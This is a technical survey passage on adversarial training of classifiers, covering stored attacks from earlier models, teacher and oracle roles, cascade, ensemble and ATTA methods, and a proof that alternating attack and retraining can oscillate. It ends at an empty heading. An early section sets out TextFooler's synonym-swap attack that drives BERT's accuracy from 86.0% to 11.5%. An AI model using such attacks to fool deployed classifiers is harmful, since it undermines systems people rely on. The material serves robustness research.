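# Adversarial training on examples from earlier models, and the teacher-student view of robust learning

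## What adversarial training is, and what earlier models and teachers contribute to it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Someone attacks the model, collects the inputs that worked, labels each with the correct answer, and trains the model on them along with its ordinary data. Researchers have applied it to spam filters, image classifiers, programs that play Go and language models.

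Adversarial examples are inputs chosen to make a model err even though the right answer is clear to whoever sets the labels. The standard example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

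Text does not allow changes that small, since a word is either kept or replaced. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a program that swaps in near-synonyms instead. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's score. It then takes those words in order of influence and tries up to 50 close synonyms for each, keeping only those that have the same part of speech and leave a sentence-similarity score high, until the label flips. One film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label flipped, though the review was still plainly negative. On short film reviews, such swaps cut the accuracy of BERT, a state-of-the-art language network at the time,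 from 86.0% to 11.5%.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the data. Adversarial training averages something else, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\;x+\delta,\;y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $D$ is the source of such pairs (in practice, the training set). The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, $S$ usually contains every $\delta$ that shifts no pixel value by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that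 training adjusts. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The max gives the model's loss on an input under the allowed change that raises it most, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over all inputs, and the min is over the parameters, to make the average as low as possible.

If the value were close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the model on inputs from $D$, but we could not infer anything about changes outside $S$. The label of $x+\delta$ is still $y$, the label of the unaltered input.

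Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for most neural networks, so people approximate it with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss: $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this step changes the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$. The iterative attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back within the budget if a step exceeds it. Mądry and colleagues found that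 networks trained on single-step attacks with a large budget fitted those attacks but showed no robustness against PGD.

### The loop, and why anyone stores old attacks

Training on attacks is easiest to follow as a loop. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, set it out as an algorithm that can wrap around any learning method, and tried it on spam filtering and handwritten digits. In outline:

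1. Train a model on the labelled data.
2. Attack that model, starting from inputs in the training set and keeping to the allowed changes.
3. Give each successful attack its correct label.
4. Add the labelled attacks to the training data.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged data.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the attack turns up nothing new.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round. When Li and colleagues' loop stopped on its own, it did so within 5 to 20 rounds. They also proved that when the loop stops because the attack finds nothing new, the loss on the enlarged data is at least as large as the loss under attack, so lowering the first limits the second. This is because the data already contain the attack on the final model for every training input the attacker would alter. The guarantee covers only the training inputs and the attacker used in step 2, and does not extend to a stronger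 one. Li and colleagues note that the bound also fails if someone removes stored attacks or changes their weight, so it doesn't apply to training on a sample from a large store.

Most adversarial training of image classifiers generates new attacks against the current weights at every training step, updates the weights once on the result, and discards the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues already worked this way, continually updating their examples to match the current model. The alternative is to keep the attacks that fooled versions one, two and three of a model and use them to train version four. These are called earlier-model examples. Because version four has different weights, an attack tuned to version one may miss version four's weaknesses.

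One reason to store adversarial examples anyway is to save computation. An iterative attack of $k$ steps adds $k$ forward and backward passes through the network for each batch of data, so training takes about $k+1$ times as long. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so their training took roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. Searches over words can take even more computation. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times for each long film review from the IMDB website. If the results are stored, each search only has to be run once. In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues collected the altered sentences that had fooled BERT, added them to the original training set, and trained BERT again from scratch, which amounts to a single round of the adversarial training loop.

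Storing attacks also lets later versions of a model keep training on earlier failures. If developers discard each attack after one update, a later version can lose resistance that an earlier one had. Researchers first used pools of attacks from past rounds with image classifiers.

Some attackers are too slow to attack the current model at every training step, so their examples have to come from earlier versions. A person may need minutes to write a misleading sentence, and a training run takes many steps in that time. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) analyses a setting in which a real attacker targets a model already in use. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner sees the input, obtains its true label and updates the model, so every attack in the resulting data was made against a version that has since changed. This setting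 suits a model that runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can notice a successful attack afterwards.

### Three things called a teacher

The loop needs a source of attacks in step 2 and a source of correct labels in step 3. Writers on the subject have used both "teacher" and "oracle" for each of these sources, and "teacher" for a third thing as well. The altered panda example shows how these three meanings differ.

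A person who looks at the picture and answers "panda" is the oracle teacher, whose label counts as correct. Ma and Ying (2020) build their theory on this role in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*. They separate the source of the inputs from the teacher, which labels them and can decline to answer when an input is unclear. The model being trained is the student. An adversarial example is then an input that the teacher labels with certainty and the student labels differently, so robustness is always relative to some teacher.

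In knowledge distillation, the outputs of a trained network, called the teacher network, serve as training targets for another network, the student. For the altered panda, the teacher network might output 0.8 for "panda" and 0.1 for "gibbon", and the student learns to reproduce those numbers. But the teacher network may itself output "gibbon", and the student then learns the mistake. Ma and Ying do allow a network to stand in for the oracle. They label an input A if the network's output for class A exceeds 0.99 and B if it is below 0.01, and give it no label in between. The network cannot be wrong in that setup because its output defines the correct label, whereas a network that labels photographs of animals can be wrong.

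The attack oracle, as Montasser and colleagues define it, receives a model and a labelled example, here the original photograph with the label "panda". It either returns an allowed alteration that the model misclassifies or certifies that none exists. It does not label anything itself. Real attacks such as PGD are weaker, because they may miss a successful alteration that exists. Li and colleagues also call their attacker an "oracle", but they do not guarantee that it is perfect.

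### Where the labels come from

Standard adversarial training gives the altered input $x+\delta$ the same label $y$ as the original input $x$, without consulting an oracle teacher. Goodfellow and colleagues compared their method to active learning, in which a model can request human labels for new inputs, but with the human replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

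An example from Jin and colleagues shows how label copying can go wrong. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The first sentence is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second is "a kid is running", so the label is "entailment". An attack then replaces "kid" in the second sentence with "girl". The kid may be a boy, so the correct label is now "neutral". An oracle teacher would change the label, but label copying keeps "entailment". If the example enters the training set, the model learns to infer "girl" from "kid". Worse, the attack would count the correct answer, "neutral", as an error.

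Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Jin and colleagues had people label a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, with 100 altered sentences per task. The labels of the original and altered versions matched for 92% of film reviews and 85% of entailment pairs. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency between human judges, but 15% is a lot of doubtful labels for a training set. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined human ratings of single word swaps with a probability calculation, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks it analysed, from four word-substitution methods, did not preserve meaning. A review can change its meaning somewhat and still be negative, so this is not a rate of wrong labels. But it does suggest that copying the original label is much less safe for words than for pixels.

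With images, a small perturbation budget removes the need for an oracle teacher to label the altered examples. If each pixel changes by one brightness step, a panda still looks like a panda to anyone, so the image can keep its original label. The assumption that the label still holds weakens as the budget grows.

### Why a fresh attacker has to judge the result

A model usually handles the attacks it was trained on, but that is little evidence that it will handle new ones. The useful test is to train or run a new attacker against the finished model, with attacks that were not in its training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that the attacker should know how the defence works and adapt to it. It also says the test should not rely only on the kind of attack used in training, because the model may have overfitted to that kind.

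Jin and colleagues retrained BERT once on stored TextFooler attacks, then ran TextFooler again. Accuracy under the new attack was 18.7% on film reviews, up from 11.5%, and 8.3% on entailment, up from 4.0%. The attack also had to change a few more words. Retraining helped, but the model still got most examples wrong under the new attack.

Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, can vary greatly with the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD attacks made in several ways, all with the same limit on how much they could change each image.

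| How the attack was made | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| 7 steps, against a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| 7 steps, against an independently trained copy of the network | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, against the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20 steps, against the network itself | 45.8% |

The copy trained on clean images is much like the model at the start of the loop, before any defence. Attacks made on that copy lowered the finished network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, so anyone who tested the network with those attacks alone would have thought it almost immune. Attacks made on the network itself brought its accuracy below 50%.

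Such comparisons can also expose a weak test. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on single-step attacks, its error rate under such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But attacks made on the original, undefended model caused 19.6% errors on the new one, slightly more than attacks made on the new model itself. Carlini and colleagues advise checking for this pattern, because an attacker with full access to a model ought to do better than one who works from a substitute. If the attacker with full access does worse, the likely explanation is that training has made the model's gradient a poor guide to the inputs that still fool it. The gap here is small and may be noise, but the 17.9% came from a one-step attack of the same kind used in training, and a stronger attacker could only have raised it.

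## Image classifiers trained on attacks made against earlier networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In the same paper, they trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and mixed a pool of stored adversarial examples into the training set throughout. They kept replacing a random part of the pool with new attacks on the current network, so at any moment the pool could hold attacks on several earlier states of the network.

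The trained network misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% when its training only penalised large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they are evidence that a pool can improve ordinary accuracy, but they don't measure robust accuracy. The gains came only when Szegedy and colleagues, in addition to altering the images, made adversarial changes to the output of each layer, kept a separate pool for each layer, and trained the layers above on it.

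The same paper contains an early measurement of transfer, which occurs when an input made to fool one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits until a network with 200 units in each hidden layer misread all of them, then gave the same digits to a network with 100 units per layer, which misread 20.3%. When they altered digits to fool the smaller network instead, the larger one misread 6.6%. Random noise with a larger average size than the alterations caused no errors in either network.

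A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran the loop with another kind of attack. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that were meaningless to people but that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. They added these images to the training set as an extra class, retrained the network, evolved new images against it, and added those to the same class. Each retrained network learned to recognise the stored images, but evolution still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds. With no perturbation budget, this attacker had an easier task than one who can only slightly alter a real digit.

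Accuracy figures from these papers, and from the experiments that followed between 2017 and 2019, are out of date because newer architectures and data augmentation have made image classifiers more robust, as Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues note in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (accepted for publication in 2025). The older experiments are still useful for understanding attacks that keep working after the network they were made for has been replaced.

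### Passing attacks from a finished network to a new one

Cascade adversarial training is the clearest example of training one network on attacks against its predecessor. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, wanted resistance to iterative attacks without the computation needed to run one at every training step. To measure which attacks transfer, they first trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, some on clean images only (undefended) and some with single-step adversarial training (defended). They then made iterative attacks on one network and tried them on another that had started from different random weights. The table shows the share of images that the network under attack still classified correctly when each pixel could change by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps.

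| Network under attack | Attacks made on an undefended network | Attacks made on a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Defended | 55.8% | 28.5% |

Iterative attacks made on one network did the most damage to another when both had been trained the same way. Na and colleagues also compared the perturbations directly and found that those made on one defended network resembled those made on another. The training method seems to determine much of where a network's weak points lie. If so, anyone preparing a defended network for attack should collect examples from another defended network.

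*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that, across 36 networks of several architectures, attacks made on adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better than attacks made on ordinary ones. The paper treats this as a risk because publishing a robust network gives attackers a better tool against other people's networks. Better transfer is useful, however, to a developer who trains on examples from earlier models.

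Na and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Train a source network with single-step adversarial training, so that half of each batch consists of single-step attacks on the current weights.
2. Run an iterative attack on the finished source network, starting from the training images and using budgets from 1 to 16 brightness steps.
3. Set up a new network with the same random starting weights as the source network.
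4. Train the new network on clean images, on the stored iterative attacks, and on cheap single-step attacks against its own current weights.

The shared starting weights in step 3 matter for deep networks. In networks of 56 and 110 layers, perturbations from networks with different starting weights resembled each other less, so stored attacks would have transferred less well without shared weights.

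In some versions, Na and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the network to give a clean image and its altered copy nearly the same internal representation. They tested 110-layer networks with the iterative attack from step 2 and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both with full access to the weights. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and it was not used in training. They ran this attack on only 100 images, so differences of a few images mean little.

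| Training of the network | Correct under the iterative attack, budget 4 | Images out of 100 that withstood Carlini-Wagner, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step only | 9.2% | 4 |
| Single-step and stored attacks | 33.4% | 5 |
| Single-step and penalty | 20.9% | 7 |
| Single-step, stored attacks and penalty | 42.5% | 15 |

Without the penalty, training on the stored examples more than tripled the network's accuracy against the iterative attack but barely changed it against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The examples made a larger difference against Carlini-Wagner only when the penalty was also used. Much of the apparent gain was therefore resistance to the kind of attack in the training data.

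Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later examined cascade training and eight other defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference. They broke six of the nine completely and one partly, but could not push the other two, including cascade training, below their claimed accuracy. For cascade training, Athalye and colleagues reported that claim as only 16% with a budget of 0.015 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 4 of 255 brightness steps. Networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, on fresh iterative attacks, kept over 70% accuracy at the same budget.

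The 16% does not appear to be a new measurement. Athalye and colleagues' summary table gives 15%, and Na and colleagues had already reported 15 out of 100 images for their best cascade network and 16 for a related network trained on attacks from undefended networks. The networks with the 16% and 70% results also differed in architecture, so the source of the attacks may not explain the whole gap. But architecture alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points.

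### Why the new network kept its own weak points

The stored iterative attacks were computed from the source network's gradients before the new network began training. There was therefore no reason to expect them to exploit the weak points that appeared as the new network's weights changed.

Na and colleagues' best cascade network resisted attacks transferred from other networks much better than direct attacks. Its accuracy never fell below 63.9% on iterative examples made on seven other networks with a budget of 16. When the iterative attack used the network's own gradient, accuracy fell to 42.5% with only a quarter of that budget. Mądry and colleagues' network had shown the same kind of gap.

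Only the single-step attacks in step 4 adapted to the new network as it changed, but training on single-step attacks may not make a network robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network can lower its loss on them in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change does much harm. Or its loss surface can become sharply curved near each image, so that the gradient at the image leads to a harmless change while other allowed changes remain harmful. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes because it is measured only on the attack that was run.

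They found the second outcome in an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, which sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. For each test image, they compared the loss from a single-step attack with the highest loss an iterative attack could find. The single-step attack reached an average of 19% of that value on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. They then changed the attack to use half of its allowed perturbation on a random step and the other half on a gradient step from the resulting point. The random step was enough to move the attack out of the curved region, and the adversarially trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

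Cascade training showed a milder form of this. The cascade network without the penalty classified 66.7% of images correctly under a single-step attack with a budget of 16, but 33.4% under an iterative attack with a budget of 4. The single-step attack did less harm even with four times the budget, so it was a poor guide to what the network still got wrong.

### Attacks from fixed outside networks

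To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the attacks from networks that the training could not influence. In ensemble adversarial training, half of each batch consists of single-step attacks. These are computed on a network chosen at random for each batch, either the one in training or one of a few pre-trained, undefended networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken attacks made on the other networks by changing its own loss surface, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

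Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on attacks made against three other networks not used in training. The table gives error rates for Inception v3 when attacks can change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps. The last column gives the error rate for the most harmful of the transferred attacks.

| Training of Inception v3 | Clean images | Single-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
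|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step attacks on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| The same, with two outside networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| The same, with three outside networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

With ordinary adversarial training, the network did worse against attacks made on other networks than against attacks made on itself, which is the warning sign that Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to look for. Training on attacks made against two other networks as well reduced the error from transferred attacks by almost seven percentage points. Adding a third network helped very little, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from generating attacks separately from the network being trained, and that using a variety of source networks adds only a little.

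The method does not stop an attacker who has the network's weights. Under iterative attacks by such an attacker, the networks failed about as often as those given ordinary single-step adversarial training, which had misclassified 58.3% of images under an attack of only two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues designed the method only for attackers who lack the weights and must build their attacks on a substitute network. They also give a bound on the error such attackers can cause, but it holds only if future attacks are not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training.

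In a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, where attackers could not interact with the defending networks, their network came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy. They then published its weights, which let other entrants attack it directly. A defence that randomly altered each image before passing it to their network kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted in the final round, including those aimed at the published weights.

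Na and colleagues trained a version of this method on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, it was 21.1% accurate under the iterative attack with a budget of 4, compared with 33.4% for cascade training, so training on iterative attacks against a defended network worked better for that test. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the two methods performed about the same, with 6 and 5 images out of 100. Neither method trained the network on iterative attacks against its own current weights.

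### Carrying attacks from one epoch to the next

An old attack can also serve as the starting point for a new one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built a method on this idea and named it ATTA. Training proceeds in epochs, each of which is one pass through all the training images. Where standard adversarial training discards each altered image, ATTA saves it and continues from it in the next epoch:

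$$x^*_{i+1} = A\big(f_{i+1},\; x,\; y,\; C(x^*_i)\big)$$

Here $x^*_i$ is the altered image from epoch $i$, $f_{i+1}$ is the network in the next epoch, and $x$ and $y$ are the clean image and its label. The attack $A$ starts from the saved image, takes one or a few gradient steps against the current network, and keeps the result within the budget around the clean image. The network then trains on that result. Training on CIFAR-10 usually flips and shifts each image at random, so a saved perturbation would land on the wrong pixels in the next epoch. The function $C$ prevents this by undoing the shift and the flip before saving. This correction raised robust accuracy after one-step ATTA training from 42.6% to 51.0%.

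Reusing attacks from earlier epochs depends on how similar the network is from one epoch to the next. Zheng and colleagues adversarially trained a network, saved copies from the three epochs before the final one, and trained three more networks by the same method from other random starting points. They measured how well attacks on each of these six transferred to the final network, using one ratio based on the number of errors and another based on the loss. Both ratios were above 0.93 for the earlier epochs and lower for the separately trained networks. One epoch changes the weights very little, so the boundaries between classes barely move, and a perturbation that crossed one before still crosses it or comes close.

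Because ATTA adds a step in each epoch, the attack also gets stronger over time. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs produced as much loss as a fresh 12-step attack. Early in training, however, the weights change so fast that old perturbations soon become useless. Zheng and colleagues therefore discarded all saved perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and restarted from the clean images with a little random noise.

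The next table compares ATTA with Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, under a budget of about 8 brightness steps. The test was a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the finished network.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, 1 step | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| Fresh, 10 steps | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step per epoch | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
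| ATTA, 10 steps per epoch | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA trains 12 to 14 times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for comparable robustness, and that it raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.2 percentage points. These gains come from different versions of the method. The version with one step per epoch achieves the large speedup and raises robust accuracy by about 4 points. The 7-point gain requires ten steps per epoch, which takes roughly a third of the usual training time and lowers accuracy on clean images by almost 4 points.

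The saving in time also has more than one cause. One-step ATTA and fresh one-step training do nearly the same amount of work on each image, but ATTA took 134 minutes and fresh training took 435. The likely reason is that ATTA had a shorter run. Zheng and colleagues trained with it for 40 epochs and used the originally recommended settings for the methods they compared it with. If so, reusing attacks made training about five times faster, because one step could replace ten, and the shorter run made it about three times faster again. The shorter run may also explain part of the gain in accuracy, since networks can lose robustness late in adversarial training. When Zheng and colleagues combined ATTA with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack, ten-step ATTA raised robust accuracy only from 56.6% to 57.3%.

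Even after these deductions, one-step ATTA clearly beat fresh one-step training, at 51.0% against 22.3%. ATTA and cascade training both reuse old attacks, and both take only steps that need little computation against the current network. Cascade training starts these steps from the clean image and leaves the stored attacks unchanged, whereas ATTA starts them from the stored attack and updates it, so the training data adapt to the network's current weak points.

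### How fast stored attacks lose their force

In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma measured how an attack's effectiveness depends on when in training it was made. They adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD attacks. They then tested the finished network on attacks made from test images using its own weights from each earlier epoch.

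The finished network classified images attacked using weights from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Attacks did more harm as the weights used to make them approached their final values, with a jump at the epoch where the schedule first cut the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update. The weights changed little after that cut, so an attack made then was nearly an attack on the finished network. A second architecture showed the same pattern.

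The early attacks may have been harmless to the later network because it had trained on them, or because its weights were so different that they were never likely to fool it. To help decide between these explanations, Gupta and colleagues trained networks on clean images alone for the first part of the run and switched to adversarial training later. These networks had never seen an early attack, yet their robust accuracy rose very quickly after the switch and ended at least as high as with the usual method. The early attacks had therefore contributed little, and leaving them out reduced training time by a factor of up to 2.5. The switch had to come before the first cut in the learning rate, because a network that had already settled on clean images did not adapt well afterwards.

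The value of a stored attack depends on how far the network's weights have moved since it was made, so its age in epochs or versions is a poor measure. Ten epochs late in training may change the weights less than one epoch at the start, and a new network with fresh starting weights is even further from the one the attack was made against.

### When an update reopens old attacks

Robust accuracy is an average, and an average can rise while some inputs become easier to attack. Angioni and colleagues studied this in the situation where a developer replaces one robust image classifier with a better one. They call an input a robustness negative flip if an attacker fails to fool the old network on it and succeeds with the new one. Over $m$ test inputs, the rate is

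$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\,\mathrm{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y}^{\,\mathrm{new}}(x''_j) \neq y_j\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}$ is the label a network predicts, and $y_j$ is the correct label. The attacker alters the same test image to produce both $x'_j$ and $x''_j$, searching for $x'_j$ against the old network and $x''_j$ against the new one. The rate therefore includes every image that was safe from the attacker before the update but not after it, even if the altered input found against the old network also fails against the new one.

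Suppose an old network withstands attack on 50 of 100 images and its replacement on 55. The replacement may have gained 5 images and lost none, or gained 12 and lost 7. Robust accuracy is 55% in both cases, but in the second the rate of robustness negative flips is 7%, and someone who relied on one of those 7 images has a less secure system than before. Angioni and colleagues found such losses when they compared state-of-the-art image classifiers with less robust predecessors.

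A pool of successful attacks offers little protection for images on which every attack against the old network failed. The pool has no examples for those images, so it gives the new network no training signal to stay resistant on them.

Angioni and colleagues' remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, takes that information from the old network itself. They fine-tune the improved network on fresh attacks, using a loss with three weighted parts. The first is the usual loss on the attacked image, which keeps the network accurate under attack. The second keeps the network's outputs close to those it gave before fine-tuning, so that the improvement is not lost. The third uses the old network as a teacher, keeping the outputs close to the old network's, but only on attacked images that the old network classifies correctly.

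In their experiments, this reduced both robustness negative flips and new mistakes on clean images, while the updated networks still became more accurate and robust. A simpler version, which added fresh attacks to an existing method for preventing new mistakes on clean images, did not prevent the loss of robustness very well. It also could not start from a network that was already better than the old one, and its settings were hard to tune.

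## A linear classifier that flips back and forth under alternating attack and retraining

In a deep network, millions of weights change at once, so it is hard to see why training on new attacks would undo what the network learned from old ones. A linear classifier is simple enough to follow one weight at a time. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that alternating between attacking and retraining such a classifier can continue forever without converging.

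### The game

Each input is a list of features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Feature $i$ averages $\mu_i$ in class $+1$ and $-\mu_i$ in class $-1$, and within a class the features are independent of one another. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

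The first term, the hinge loss, is zero when the sum has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

The attacker may shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\epsilon$, because the attacker can then push the feature's average in each class to zero or past it.

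The learner tries to minimize the loss and the attacker tries to maximize it, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. In each round, the attacker finds the shift that most increases the loss for the current weights, and the learner then finds the weights that minimize the loss on the shifted data. Each move is a best response to the other player's last move. The learner trains only on the latest attacks, whereas the loop of Li and colleagues keeps every attack.

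### Why the weights flip

The attacker does the most damage by moving each feature the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, so $\delta_i=-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. This shift is the same for every input in a class, so the whole class moves towards the decision boundary. If $w_i$ is positive, the average of feature $i$ in class $+1$ moves from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i-\epsilon$. If the feature is non-robust, this new average is zero or negative, so on average the feature now points to neither class or to the wrong one.

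The learner then fits the shifted data. Suppose its best weights still included a positive $w_i$. Setting that weight to zero would not raise the average loss, because the feature gives no help on average and is independent of the others, and the hinge loss is convex. It would also lower the penalty by $\lambda w_i^2/2$. The positive weight was therefore not optimal, so the new $w_i$ must be negative or zero. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a negative weight becomes positive or zero.

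A non-robust weight therefore never keeps its sign for two rounds in a row, and each round moves the weights by at least the size of the non-robust weights they started with:

$$\lVert w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\rVert_2^2\;\ge\sum_{i\ \text{non-robust}}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

The weights can only converge if the non-robust ones shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues describe a family of data sets on which this never happens. One feature equals the label with probability $p$ and is its opposite otherwise. Many other features each have a small positive mean of less than $\epsilon/2$. Each of these weak features is a poor predictor of the label alone, but many of them together can predict it better than the first feature does. Because their means are below $\epsilon/2$, an attack on positive weights makes the means negative and moves them further from zero than before. The attacked features therefore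 predict the label more strongly, with the opposite sign, so the learner still benefits from using them.

The theorem also requires bounded variances, enough weak features and a large enough $\lambda$. As the combined signal of the weak features grows without limit, the lower bound on $\lambda$ approaches $\bar\sigma^2/(2(1-p)^2)$, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is a weighted average of the features' variances. With $p=0.7$ and an average variance of 1, $\lambda$ has to exceed 5.6, which is a heavy penalty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the weights may also oscillate with a smaller $\lambda$.

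### The equilibrium that alternating play misses

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, here an attack and a classifier, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Balcan and colleagues prove that this game has one by constructing it. The attacker shifts robust features by the full $\epsilon$, but shifts each non-robust feature only by its own mean, so that the feature averages zero in both classes. The learner's best weight for such a feature is exactly zero, and with that weight the attacker gains nothing by shifting the feature any further. They also prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

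Alternating play misses this point because the attacker uses the whole budget on any feature with a nonzero weight, which overshoots the shift that would make the feature useless. The learner can get there by putting the formula for the worst attack into the loss before minimising it:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

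Here $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attack now changes along with the weights during the minimisation, so flipping a weight's sign doesn't avoid it. This is Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective with a weight penalty, for a model simple enough that the inner maximum has an exact formula. Balcan and colleagues call the method optimal adversarial training.

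They compared the two methods on artificial data with one feature that was correct 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. After alternating training, the classifier was right on 100% of clean inputs and 0% of attacked ones. Optimal adversarial training scored 70% on both, which is what a classifier gets by relying on the one robust feature, so robustness lowered clean accuracy by 30 points. The weights under alternating training kept fluctuating from round to round, although the experiment used $\lambda=0.01$, far too small to satisfy the theorem's condition. The experiment is therefore evidence that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, not a test of the theorem.

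Another experiment used linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 in MNIST images, with a budget of 64/255 per pixel and five gradient steps per round. By round 10, robust accuracy was around 80% with optimal adversarial training and 20% with alternating training. Under alternating training, the weights kept changing by about 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as under optimal adversarial training. With a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% for optimal adversarial training and 0% for alternating training, and with 128/255 it was 0% for both.

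### Keeping every past attack

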